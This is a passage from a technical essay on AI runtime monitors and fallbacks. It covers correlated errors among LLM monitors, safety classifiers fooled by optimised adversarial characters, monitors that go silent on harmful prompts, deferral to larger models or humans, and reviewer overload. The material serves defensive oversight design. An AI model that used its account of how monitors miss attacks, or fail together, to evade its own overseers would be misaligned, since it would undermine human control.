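With a correlation of 0.5, both monitors miss 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5% of dangerous commands. The second monitor then exposes 45% of the first one's misses, instead of the 90% it would expose if the monitors were independent. With a correlation of 1, it exposes none.

### Programs that failed together

N-version programming relies on independent errors. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output. To test whether the versions fail independently, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

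Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates implied about 126 if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked only one of these. Programmers who had studied at different universities still made some of the same mistakes.

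Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The result has since held up with AI programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Among the 48 versions that passed the first 200 tests, two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Many versions made the same geometric error, calculating the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

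Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority of three. But more than half of the single-version failures came from one very bad program, which two better ones could always outvote. Voting did little to correct the shared error. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 5,452 failed at least once, and those averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419.

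### Correlated errors among language models

Language models share much of their training data, and their errors overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so better monitors may make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

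Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. They read each model's judgment from its text output and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. With probes, the second model exposed on average only about two-fifths of the better model's errors. Both probes in a pair accepted the same false claim less often than both text outputs did (9% of false claims against 13%), but only because the probes were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs.

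Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth is

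effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many such judges the panel adds, it can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority answer was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the time when at least one dissented. Disagreement therefore helps predict errors, but it would make a poor trigger here. The judges split on 681 of 1,000 items, so a trigger that fired on any dissent would catch about 90% of the panel's errors but also fire on about 60% of its correct answers, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. People also disagreed about many of these items, so clearer questions might produce fewer false alarms.

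An ensemble can also consist of one model sampled many times. In the earlier comparison of repeated agent runs, agreement was a modest signal of success, and it can be weaker still on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, agreed with itself at least 80% of the time on 77% of the sets, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. A trigger that fired below 80% agreement would have caught only about 29% of the wrong majority answers, with a false alarm rate of about 17%. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached 80% agreement on fewer sets (62%), but its majority answer was wrong in only 36% of those.

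The coding forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected show how often models can agree on a wrong prediction. Before work began, their three models all predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models instead looked for bugs in finished patches, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct. Per 100 tasks, wrong agreements fell from about 76 to 27, and correct ones rose from about 11 to 17. The bug-finding prompt may not explain all of the improvement, since the models in that condition also had a patch to inspect. A disagreement trigger would also have fired on 56% of tasks instead of 13%, and the results don't show how many of those extra alarms would have been useful.

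### What a second classifier detects

Disagreement works better as a trigger when something has fooled one monitor in particular. Leong took 49 harmful prompts that one of the DeBERTa safety classifiers scored as safe after an algorithm had added characters to fool it. Llama Guard then scored the same prompts, and an alarm fired if the gap between the two scores was larger than 95% of the gaps on clean inputs, so about 5% of clean inputs would also set it off. The alarm flagged 37 of the 49 prompts (76%). It flagged only 6 of 49 when Leong replaced the optimised characters with random ones of the same length, so it was responding to more than strange text.

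In another test, GPT-4o-mini was the first monitor and GPT-4.1 the second. They never disagreed enough to raise an alarm on 150 harmless prompts, which is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 2.5%. They raised only one alarm on 50 harmful prompts because both generally recognized the content as harmful, with average danger scores of 0.81 and 0.78.

Disagreement therefore measures how much the monitors differ, not how dangerous a prompt is. The 49 missing alarms wouldn't matter in a system that blocks whatever the first monitor flags, but a trigger based only on disagreement would leave the AI's authority unchanged in all 49 cases. It would also fail to fire if both monitors had wrongly scored the prompts as safe. A designer should treat it as a warning when both monitors flag a prompt, and use disagreement to look for what one monitor missed.

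### Which monitors to pair

Using monitors from different developers may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that doing so lowered the error correlation between probes of one type from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

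The accuracy of each monitor often matters more than low correlation between them. In the example with 10% miss rates, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Cutting each miss rate to 8% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 also reduces them to 3.3%. A designer who replaces an accurate monitor with a weaker one for variety can easily end up with more joint misses.

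Targeted attacks are a partial exception. The best second classifier in Leong's test was Text-Moderation, which has the same architecture and size as the fooled classifier but a different training history. It flagged 46 of the 49 prompts, nine more than Llama Guard. It mattered that the attack had not been optimised against the second classifier, but an attacker who knows both monitors can search for inputs that fool both.

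Knight and Leveson note that engineers of redundant hardware search for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them. They mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. For agent monitors, a common cause might be a summary that both monitors read instead of the command itself. If the summary leaves out a deletion, both will miss it, even if they are excellent models from different developers. Giving one monitor the raw command, or replacing that monitor with a program that checks which files would change, removes the common cause. Asking both models to reason at greater length may not help, since step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation in Kohli's panel from 0.39 to 0.46.

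The surest way to choose a pair of monitors is to run both on known failures and count the failures that both miss. Gorbett and colleagues can find a minimum number of shared errors without labels. They ask both models about two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. The method misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent, so a low count isn't evidence that the monitors are independent.

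### Whether one, most or all must object

The voting rule sets the balance between missed failures and false alarms. In this invented example, each of two monitors detects 90% of coming failures and has a false alarm rate of 5%. The last two columns assume a correlation of 0.5 between the monitors' misses and between their false alarms.

| Trigger fires when | Detection / false alarms, independent | Likelihood ratio | Detection / false alarms, correlated | Likelihood ratio |
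|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one objects | 99% / 9.8% | 10 | 94.5% / 7.4% | 13 |
| Both object | 81% / 0.25% | 324 | 85.5% / 2.6% | 33 |
| Exactly one objects | 18% / 9.5% | 1.9 | 9% / 4.8% | 1.9 |

An alarm from a single monitor has a likelihood ratio of 18. Demoting the system when either of two monitors raises an alarm catches more failures, but makes each alarm weaker evidence. If 1% of cases fail, the 7% demotion threshold from the earlier worked example requires a ratio of about 7.5. The either-monitor rule meets this requirement, but only because it includes cases where both monitors raise an alarm. When only one does, the ratio is 1.9, which would justify a demotion only if at least one case in 26 failed. Such a split may still justify a smaller step, such as running a third monitor. It is also stronger evidence when the monitor that raised the alarm rarely raises false ones.

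Correlated errors weaken the second rule the most. If 0.1% of cases fail, an alarm needs a likelihood ratio of about 75 to justify reducing the system's authority. Two objections easily reach that ratio if the monitors are independent, but not if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. An operator who wrongly assumed independence would adopt a trigger that does more harm than good.

With more monitors, a majority can outvote the one that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine out of ten of those the majority got wrong. A trigger that fires on any dissent would fire in those cases,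 but each extra monitor also adds false alarms. The combined false alarm rate lies between the highest individual rate and the sum of the individual rates. In Leong's test, Text-Moderation and Llama Guard together flagged 48 of the 49 prompts, and a third classifier added no detections.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole panel of monitors will fail together. Suppose that three monitors each miss half of all failures and that every pair is independent. All three could miss the same failure a quarter of the time, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a model fitted to their pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%, but any panel that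 relies on at least one monitor flagging a failure needs its rate of joint failure measured directly.

### When a monitor gives no valid answer

A voting rule also has to specify what happens when a monitor times out or returns unreadable output. Leong asked three reasoning models to rate the danger of 100 prompts, with each reply limited to 16 tokens. All three used every token on hidden reasoning and returned nothing for any prompt. With a limit of 500 tokens, they gave valid scores for at least 99 of the 100 prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly.

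The missing answers didn't cause an error message. In one of Leong's own tests, the software converted each empty reply to the maximum danger score, so the models appeared to flag everything as dangerous. Software that defaulted to "safe" would have approved everything, and two monitors with the same default would have shown no disagreement.

Monitors can also fail to answer more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. OpenAI's o3 needed a token limit of about 46 to answer half of the harmless prompts, but about 117 to answer half of the harmful ones with added characters. At a limit of 80, it should answer nearly all the harmless prompts, but it answered only 13% of the harmful ones. The harmful prompts were also longer, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, an operator who tested the monitor only on ordinary traffic wouldn't notice the problem.

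Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a failure of the monitor, not as a judgment that the input is safe. Suppose three independent monitors vote, each with the error rates in the table, and two must object. Together they detect about 97% of failures, with a false alarm rate of 0.7%. If one stops responding and the software counts the missing reply as approval, both of the others must object, and detection falls to 81%. If the software counts it as an objection, detection rises to 99%, but the false alarm rate rises to nearly 10%. For a command that can't be undone, the designer could accept those false alarms or hold the command until the third monitor responds. For a harmless file read, the two remaining monitors are probably enough while an operator repairs the third.

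## Choosing the fallback and deferring to people

Even a good alarm does harm if the fallback handles the flagged cases worse than the AI would have. In the demotion threshold, p > q + c/L, the fallback's failure rate q matters as much as the signal, and designers often know less about q. They can choose from four main kinds of fallback.

| Fallback | When it does better than the AI | How it can fail |
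|---|---|---|
| Safe stop | Doing nothing costs less than a mistake | The system stops in a dangerous place or halfway through a task |
| Simple verified controller | Engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe from its current state | The alarm comes too late, or the controller needs a sensor that has failed |
| Another model | It is right on many of the cases that the first model gets wrong | It makes the same mistakes |
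| A person | The person knows or notices something that the AI doesn't | The handover is too sudden, or too many cases arrive at once |

A safe stop is usually the easiest fallback to build. When an unattended Claude Code session reaches its limit on blocked commands, the program stops, and nobody has to be on call. But whether stopping is safe depends on the system's state. A car can stop safely in a car park but not on a railway crossing, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. The designer therefore has to make sure the system can reach a safe stopping place whenever an alarm might trigger the fallback.

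### Keeping a recovery plan ready

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) shows how to plan a fallback for robots that rely on a neural network to see. In its main example, a delivery drone uses a camera and a neural network to avoid obstacles, and a monitor fires if the images become too unlike the training data. Landing immediately may then be unsafe, because the drone could be above a road or trees and can no longer rely on its vision to check. Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier designs for assuming that some fallback, such as handing control to a person, is always safe.

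Their method starts from a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe using only the measurements that survive the failure. Let x be the robot's state, g(x) the surviving measurements, π the recovery policy and w a disturbance such as wind, and let f give the next state. A set R of safe states is a recovery set if

f(x, π(g(x)), w) is in R for every x in R and every possible w

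The states in which the drone is motionless on the ground, away from the road, form such a set, because a landed drone with its motors off doesn't need to see. While the drone flies, its controller repeats four steps:

1. Plan a normal route towards the goal.
2. Plan an escape that reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps without the camera. It has to work for any expected wind and for any error in the drone's estimated position up to a stated limit.
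3. Make both plans begin with the same command, and carry out that command.
4. If the monitor fires at the next step, follow the rest of the escape plan. Otherwise, plan again.

The two plans share their first command, so the drone is still on the escape route after carrying it out. As long as the monitor hasn't missed a fault, the drone always has a plan that it made while the camera was reliable. The Simplex architecture relies on a similar argument, but it normally requires knowledge of the machine's full state, which the drone can no longer estimate.

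Keeping the escape available changes how the drone flies even when nothing is wrong. In one simulation, it had to cross a road on which it must not land. It slowed down on the near side, where it could still land safely, and crossed only after finding an escape plan that reached the far side. A comparison controller flew normally and looked for an escape only after its vision had failed, and it came down on the road. (The drone simulations assumed a perfect monitor.)

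The second test used a realistic flight simulator and an imperfect monitor. An aircraft taxied along a runway, estimating its position with a neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. In some runs, rain, snow or darkness made the estimates unreliable. The fallback was to brake to a stop. Sinha and colleagues, who had trained the network, calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. With a 10% limit on the risk of failure, the aircraft never left the runway. Because this was a simulation, they could also replay, without the fallback, the runs in which it had triggered. The aircraft failed in over 80% of these replays, and this share is the alarm precision.

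The monitor's guarantee depends on recorded faults. If the calibration runs contain n faults and resemble the runs in use, the chance of missing a fault is at most δ + 1/(n + 1), where δ is a tolerance that the designer sets. Limiting this chance to 5% therefore requires at least 19 recorded faults, and limiting it to 1% requires at least 99. With fewer, the monitor can meet the limit only by firing every time. If conditions in use differ from those in calibration, the guarantee weakens by an amount that nobody can bound tightly without further assumptions.

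A designer can apply the same idea to software agents, even though they have no equations of motion, by allowing a risky step only while there is a tested way to undo it. For example, an agent could migrate a copy of the database and switch over at the end, or keep the old password valid until the new one works. The undo method shouldn't depend on the component under suspicion, so a rollback script that the agent wrote earlier in the same session is a poor choice.

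### Handing over to a stronger model

When no simple controller can do the job, the fallback is often a larger model. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) hands over one action at a time. A small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action, and the system computes the action's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its tokens were on average under the small model. If the perplexity is above a threshold, a large model reasons from scratch, and the system executes the large model's action without a further check.

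Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold by running the small model alone on 100 episodes and picking the value at which the large model would have been called about five times per episode. This fixes the approximate number of calls but not the probability of failure at which a handover happens, which may be far from the demotion threshold. The number of calls is only approximate because each action by the large model changes the situations that the small model meets next.

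They tested the method on 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, the text-based game described earlier. These are the results for one pair of models, with total costs for the test.

| Who chooses the actions | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (Qwen3-80B) alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Small model, with random steps handed to the large one | 76.0% | $13.84 |
| Small model, with high-perplexity steps handed over | 79.0% | $15.39 |
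| Large model (Qwen3-480B) alone | 79.3% | $52.44 |

Handing about 15% of the steps to the large model matched its performance at less than a third of the cost. But choosing steps at random produced 7.7 of the 10.7 points of improvement, so most of the benefit came from having the large model take some steps, regardless of which ones. The remaining three points are about the size of the standard error, although Piatrashyn and colleagues report a difference in the same direction for every pair of models they tested. A modest benefit from the signal would be consistent with perplexity's AUROC of 0.68 on steps that another model had labelled as right or wrong.

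Most handovers in ALFWorld came late in the episode, as the small model became less certain the further it went down a bad path. The large model then has to start from whatever situation the small one has created. In a game, this adds some extra steps, but it would matter much more if an earlier action had deleted something.

In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) hand over the rest of the task instead of a single action. Their weak agent operates a desktop computer, and they score it by comparing its internal activations with those from its own past successes and failures. One threshold applies before the agent starts and another after each action. To hand over a share P of all tasks when the first threshold already hands over a share P₀, the second must hand over (P − P₀)/(1 − P₀) of the remaining tasks. If the target is 64% and the first threshold hands over 40%, the second must hand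 over 40% of the rest. A single high score triggers a handover, so they set the second threshold using the highest score in each past run. Setting it using the scores of individual steps would have handed over too many tasks.

With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the weak agent and Claude Opus 5 as the strong one, the system escalated 64.1% of tasks and completed 73.7% overall. Opus 5 alone completed 72.9%, the weak agent alone completed 37.4%, and random escalation at nearly the same rate completed 61.7%. The system cost $0.41 per task, 19% less than Opus 5 alone.

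Escalation alone, however, brought success to 67.9%, which didn't match Opus 5. The rest of the gain appeared when Wang and colleagues had the weak model keep monitoring after the handover. Every three steps, it assesses the situation, and if its uncertainty score is high, the strong model has to reconsider its next action. Their percentages imply that this version completed 15 more of the 262 tasks, but the weak model intervened in only five of those 15, and in 31 tasks overall. The oversight couldn't have caused the other ten successes, so chance differences between runs probably explain much of the improvement.

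Wang and colleagues also point out that their score estimates how likely the weak agent is to fail, not how much the strong agent would help. If both struggle with the same tasks, as in Shaikh's programming tests, routing tasks by this score will send the strong agent many that it also fails.

Longer reasoning can also prevent a handover. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, describe how a small model that keeps reasoning after it has settled on an action can become more confident in that action even when it is poor. Its perplexity then drops below the threshold, and the system doesn't defer. They therefore stop the reasoning once the action has stabilised, and choose the stopping rule and the deferral threshold together. They test each candidate pair on held-out episodes and accept only pairs that meet a minimum average reward and a maximum deferral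 rate, with 90% confidence overall.

If no pair passes, the agent reasons at full length and never defers to the large model. The paper calls this default conservative because it can't exceed the budget for calls to the large model. But it gives the small model full authority when no tested setting has met the reward requirement. Where mistakes would be serious, a designer should instead have the agent defer every action to the large model, or stop if the large model can't take them all.

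### Learning when a person would do better

A confidence threshold sends cases to a person based only on how likely the AI is to be wrong. Learning to defer trains a rule on cases where both the AI's and the person's answers are known, so the rule can also account for where the person goes wrong.

| Kind of case | AI's error rate | Person's error rate | Cost if the AI decides | Cost if the person decides |
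|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2% | 3% | 2 | 5 |
| Needs local knowledge | 6% | 1% | 6 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar format | 20% | 4% | 20 | 6 |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 25% | 20 | 27 |

A rule that defers whenever the AI's error rate is above 7% sends the last two kinds of case to the person. For one case of each kind, the total expected loss is 2 + 6 + 6 + 27 = 41. Lowering the threshold to 5% reduces this to 38, the lowest total possible with any threshold. No threshold on the AI's confidence can separate unfamiliar formats from ambiguous cases, because the AI is equally likely to be wrong about each. A rule that compares the AI with the person defers the two kinds in the middle and leaves the ambiguous cases with the AI, which reduces the total to 31.

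*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of the demotion threshold. The best rule assigns each case to the decision-maker, human or machine, with the lowest expected loss given the input, where the loss includes any error and a penalty for consulting that decision-maker. With one AI, one person and a penalty only for consulting the person, this is the demotion threshold, except that p and q vary from case to case.

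Training can't easily minimise this cost directly, because it jumps whenever the rule changes its choice. A common solution is to have the rule output a probability for each decision-maker and to minimise

Σⱼ (C − cⱼ) × (−ln probability of choosing j)

where cⱼ is the cost of decision-maker j on that case and C is the highest possible cost. If an error costs 1 and a review 0.02, C is 1.02, and the weights C − cⱼ are as follows.

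| AI | Person | Weight on keeping the case with the AI | Weight on deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Right | Wrong | 1.02 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.02 | 0 |

Training pushes the rule strongly towards deferring when only the AI is wrong, but has almost no effect when the person is wrong too, since deferring wouldn't have helped. A detector trained only to predict the AI's errors would treat both cases as equally good reasons for an alarm.

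Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish two ways of training such a rule. In the single-stage version, the AI and the deferral rule are trained together, so the AI can specialise in cases that people find hard. In the two-stage version, only the deferral rule is trained because the AI is already fixed, as it is for a company that buys access to a language model. They prove that minimising certain substitute losses also leads to good deferral decisions. Such proofs can't make up for missing data. If people have reviewed only the cases that an old trigger flagged, their error rate on the other cases is unknown.

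The standard theory also assumes that a person's error rate depends only on the case, so it is the same at the start of a shift as at the end, and that the information the person sees is fixed. Montreuil and colleagues relax the second assumption with a rule that chooses both who should decide and which extra information to provide them. For an agent, that could mean deciding whether the reviewer sees only the proposed command or also a list of the files it would change. The extra information is worth providing if the reduction in the reviewer's expected loss outweighs the time or money needed to get it.

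### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening provides some of the largest tests of sending cases to people according to an AI's score. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports results from Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software scored every scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

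The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 in the control group (about 93). The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's target of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it doesn't show that AI support reduced interval cancers. AusDoc's title, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, therefore overstates the result.

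Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly tested negative. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial can't show how much of the extra detection came from the routing and how much from the highlighted areas.

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI. The software's only authority was to waive the second reader, and it lost that authority when the score was 10. If it gave a low score by mistake, one radiologist could still find the cancer. MASAI is good evidence for using a risk score to allocate extra review, but it doesn't show that the software could safely clear scans alone.

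The German PRAIM study (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. The software marked some scans as normal and prompted radiologists to look again if they had judged a scan normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious. With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3). But radiologists chose when to use the software, so differences between the two groups of scans may explain part of the result, even after statistical adjustment.

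Results from other fields are less encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

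In nearly all of these experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made every final decision, so they provide little evidence about a system that sends people only selected cases. They do show that adding a person doesn't necessarily improve decisions, since a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI may overrule it when it is right.

### A sudden handover

People who are competent in ordinary conditions may perform poorly when they have to take control without warning. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, the measured airspeeds became inconsistent at 2:10:05, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode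 with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, so the two copilots had to take over.

The pilot who took over made inappropriate control inputs that destabilised the aircraft. The crew didn't connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and nobody recognised that the aircraft was approaching a stall, in which the wings lose lift. By the time the captain came back, a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft had already stalled. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the handover, and everyone on board died.

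The trigger worked as intended, since the airspeeds were inconsistent and the autopilot could no longer rely on them. But the ice had also taken away the readings the copilots would normally have used to fly by hand. Neither had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A designer who estimated q from the pilots' ordinary flying would have badly underestimated the risk.

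In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed a lower court's decision and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash, finding them "solely and entirely responsible" (Dawn, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, 2026). Airbus (2026) said it would appeal and noted that the ruling went against the public prosecutor's submissions.

Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent can often give its reviewer time. If the agent pauses before a database command, the reviewer can read the history and ask questions while nothing gets worse. The nearest equivalent to flight 447 is an agent that loses its authority while responding to a security breach or moving a live service. For work like that, the designer needs a fallback that keeps the system stable while a person catches up, and the people on call need practice with the faults that set off the trigger.

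### When every system asks at once

Even well-prepared reviewers can't help if they have too many requests. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a person a request to confirm the decision, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

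Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that passengers and other drivers saw Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, and such gridlock may be hard to clear if remote staff deal with each car separately. Waiting for an answer is a reasonable fallback for one car at a quiet junction, but a hazard when many cars do it at once.

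Deferring to people can quickly exhaust their capacity to review. Suppose 100 agents each defer twice an hour and carry on with other work in the meantime, and each review takes six minutes. Each hour's 200 reviews take 1,200 minutes, enough to occupy 20 reviewers without a pause. In practice, 20 isn't enough, because requests arrive unevenly and reviewers with no slack can never clear a backlog. Under the standard queueing assumptions of random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, the average wait would be about four and a half minutes with 21 reviewers and 15 seconds with 25.

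Those five spare reviewers can handle random variation in the number of requests, but not a surge that comes from many agents deferring for the same reason. If the agents defer independently, there will be between about 170 and 230 requests in most hours. If a change that affects all of them, such as a faulty software update, raises deferrals fivefold, there will be 1,000 requests an hour, which would take 100 reviewers. A team of 25 can handle 250, so the backlog grows by 750 an hour. A request that arrives at the end of the first hour waits three hours for an answer.

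If the agents pause while they wait for review, the queue stops growing, but most of the work stops too. At the higher rate, each agent needs a review after every six minutes of work. With 25 reviewers, about 25 agents would be running at any time, 25 under review and 50 waiting.

The operator could limit the load by sending people only the riskiest 250 cases an hour. But during the surge, three-quarters of the flagged cases would go ahead without review, just when the agents may be least reliable. This may be acceptable for actions that are easy to undo, but actions that can't be undone should stay on hold. Waiting time is part of the switching cost c, so a long queue raises the demotion threshold. Asking reviewers to work faster is a poor solution because hurried people make more mistakes and pay less attention to each alarm.

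When many cars ask people the same question, it is often better to answer it once for all of them. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces the number of requests by giving the cars more authority. Whether it is safe depends on how often a person's answer had changed what a car did, and Waymo's account doesn't include that figure.

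An operator can also act before the queue becomes unmanageable. The number of requests across a fleet is an uncertainty signal that no single car or agent has. If it doubles within a few minutes, the operator could stop giving agents new tasks and let those that can safely finish or park do so, while reviewers still have time for the rest.

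## How people respond to frequent alarms

Reviewers who have time for every request may still stop reading carefully if most requests turn out to need no action. Researchers call this alarm fatigue and have studied it mostly in hospitals, where bedside monitors sound when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. The term often combines three separate claims: that most alarms need no action, that people respond less as alarms accumulate, and that harm follows. Hospital studies provide strong support for the first claim, moderate support for the second and only weak support for the third.

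### Most hospital alarms need no action

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak electrical signal at some of the sensors, set off 45% of the alarms they checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too.

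Even a correct alarm may not need action. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, after leaving out a patient whose implanted device was already treating the condition. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Better settings could have prevented many of the unnecessary alarms. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat set off more than 30,000 of them. Half were for a high heart rate, because the patient's rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute and nobody had raised the limit from the hospital's default of 130.

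### Slower responses after many alarms

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues measured how staff responded to alarms, which Drew and colleagues had not done. Bonafide's team filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward needed no action. The team timed how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, and grouped the results by how many unnecessary alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

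| Unit and previous unnecessary alarms | Alarms timed | Median response (minutes) | Time to answer 75% of alarms (minutes) | Response time from a statistical model (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
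| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

In intensive care, responses clearly slowed as alarms accumulated. On the ward, the median response time was shortest after 80 or more unnecessary alarms, but a quarter of the alarms in that group went unanswered for almost an hour.

Fatigue is one possible explanation for the nurses' slow responses. The study was too small to adjust for workload, so some nurses may have been slow because they were busy with another patient. Others may have learned that a particular child's alarms were usually harmless, which is a reasonable inference rather than a lapse of attention.

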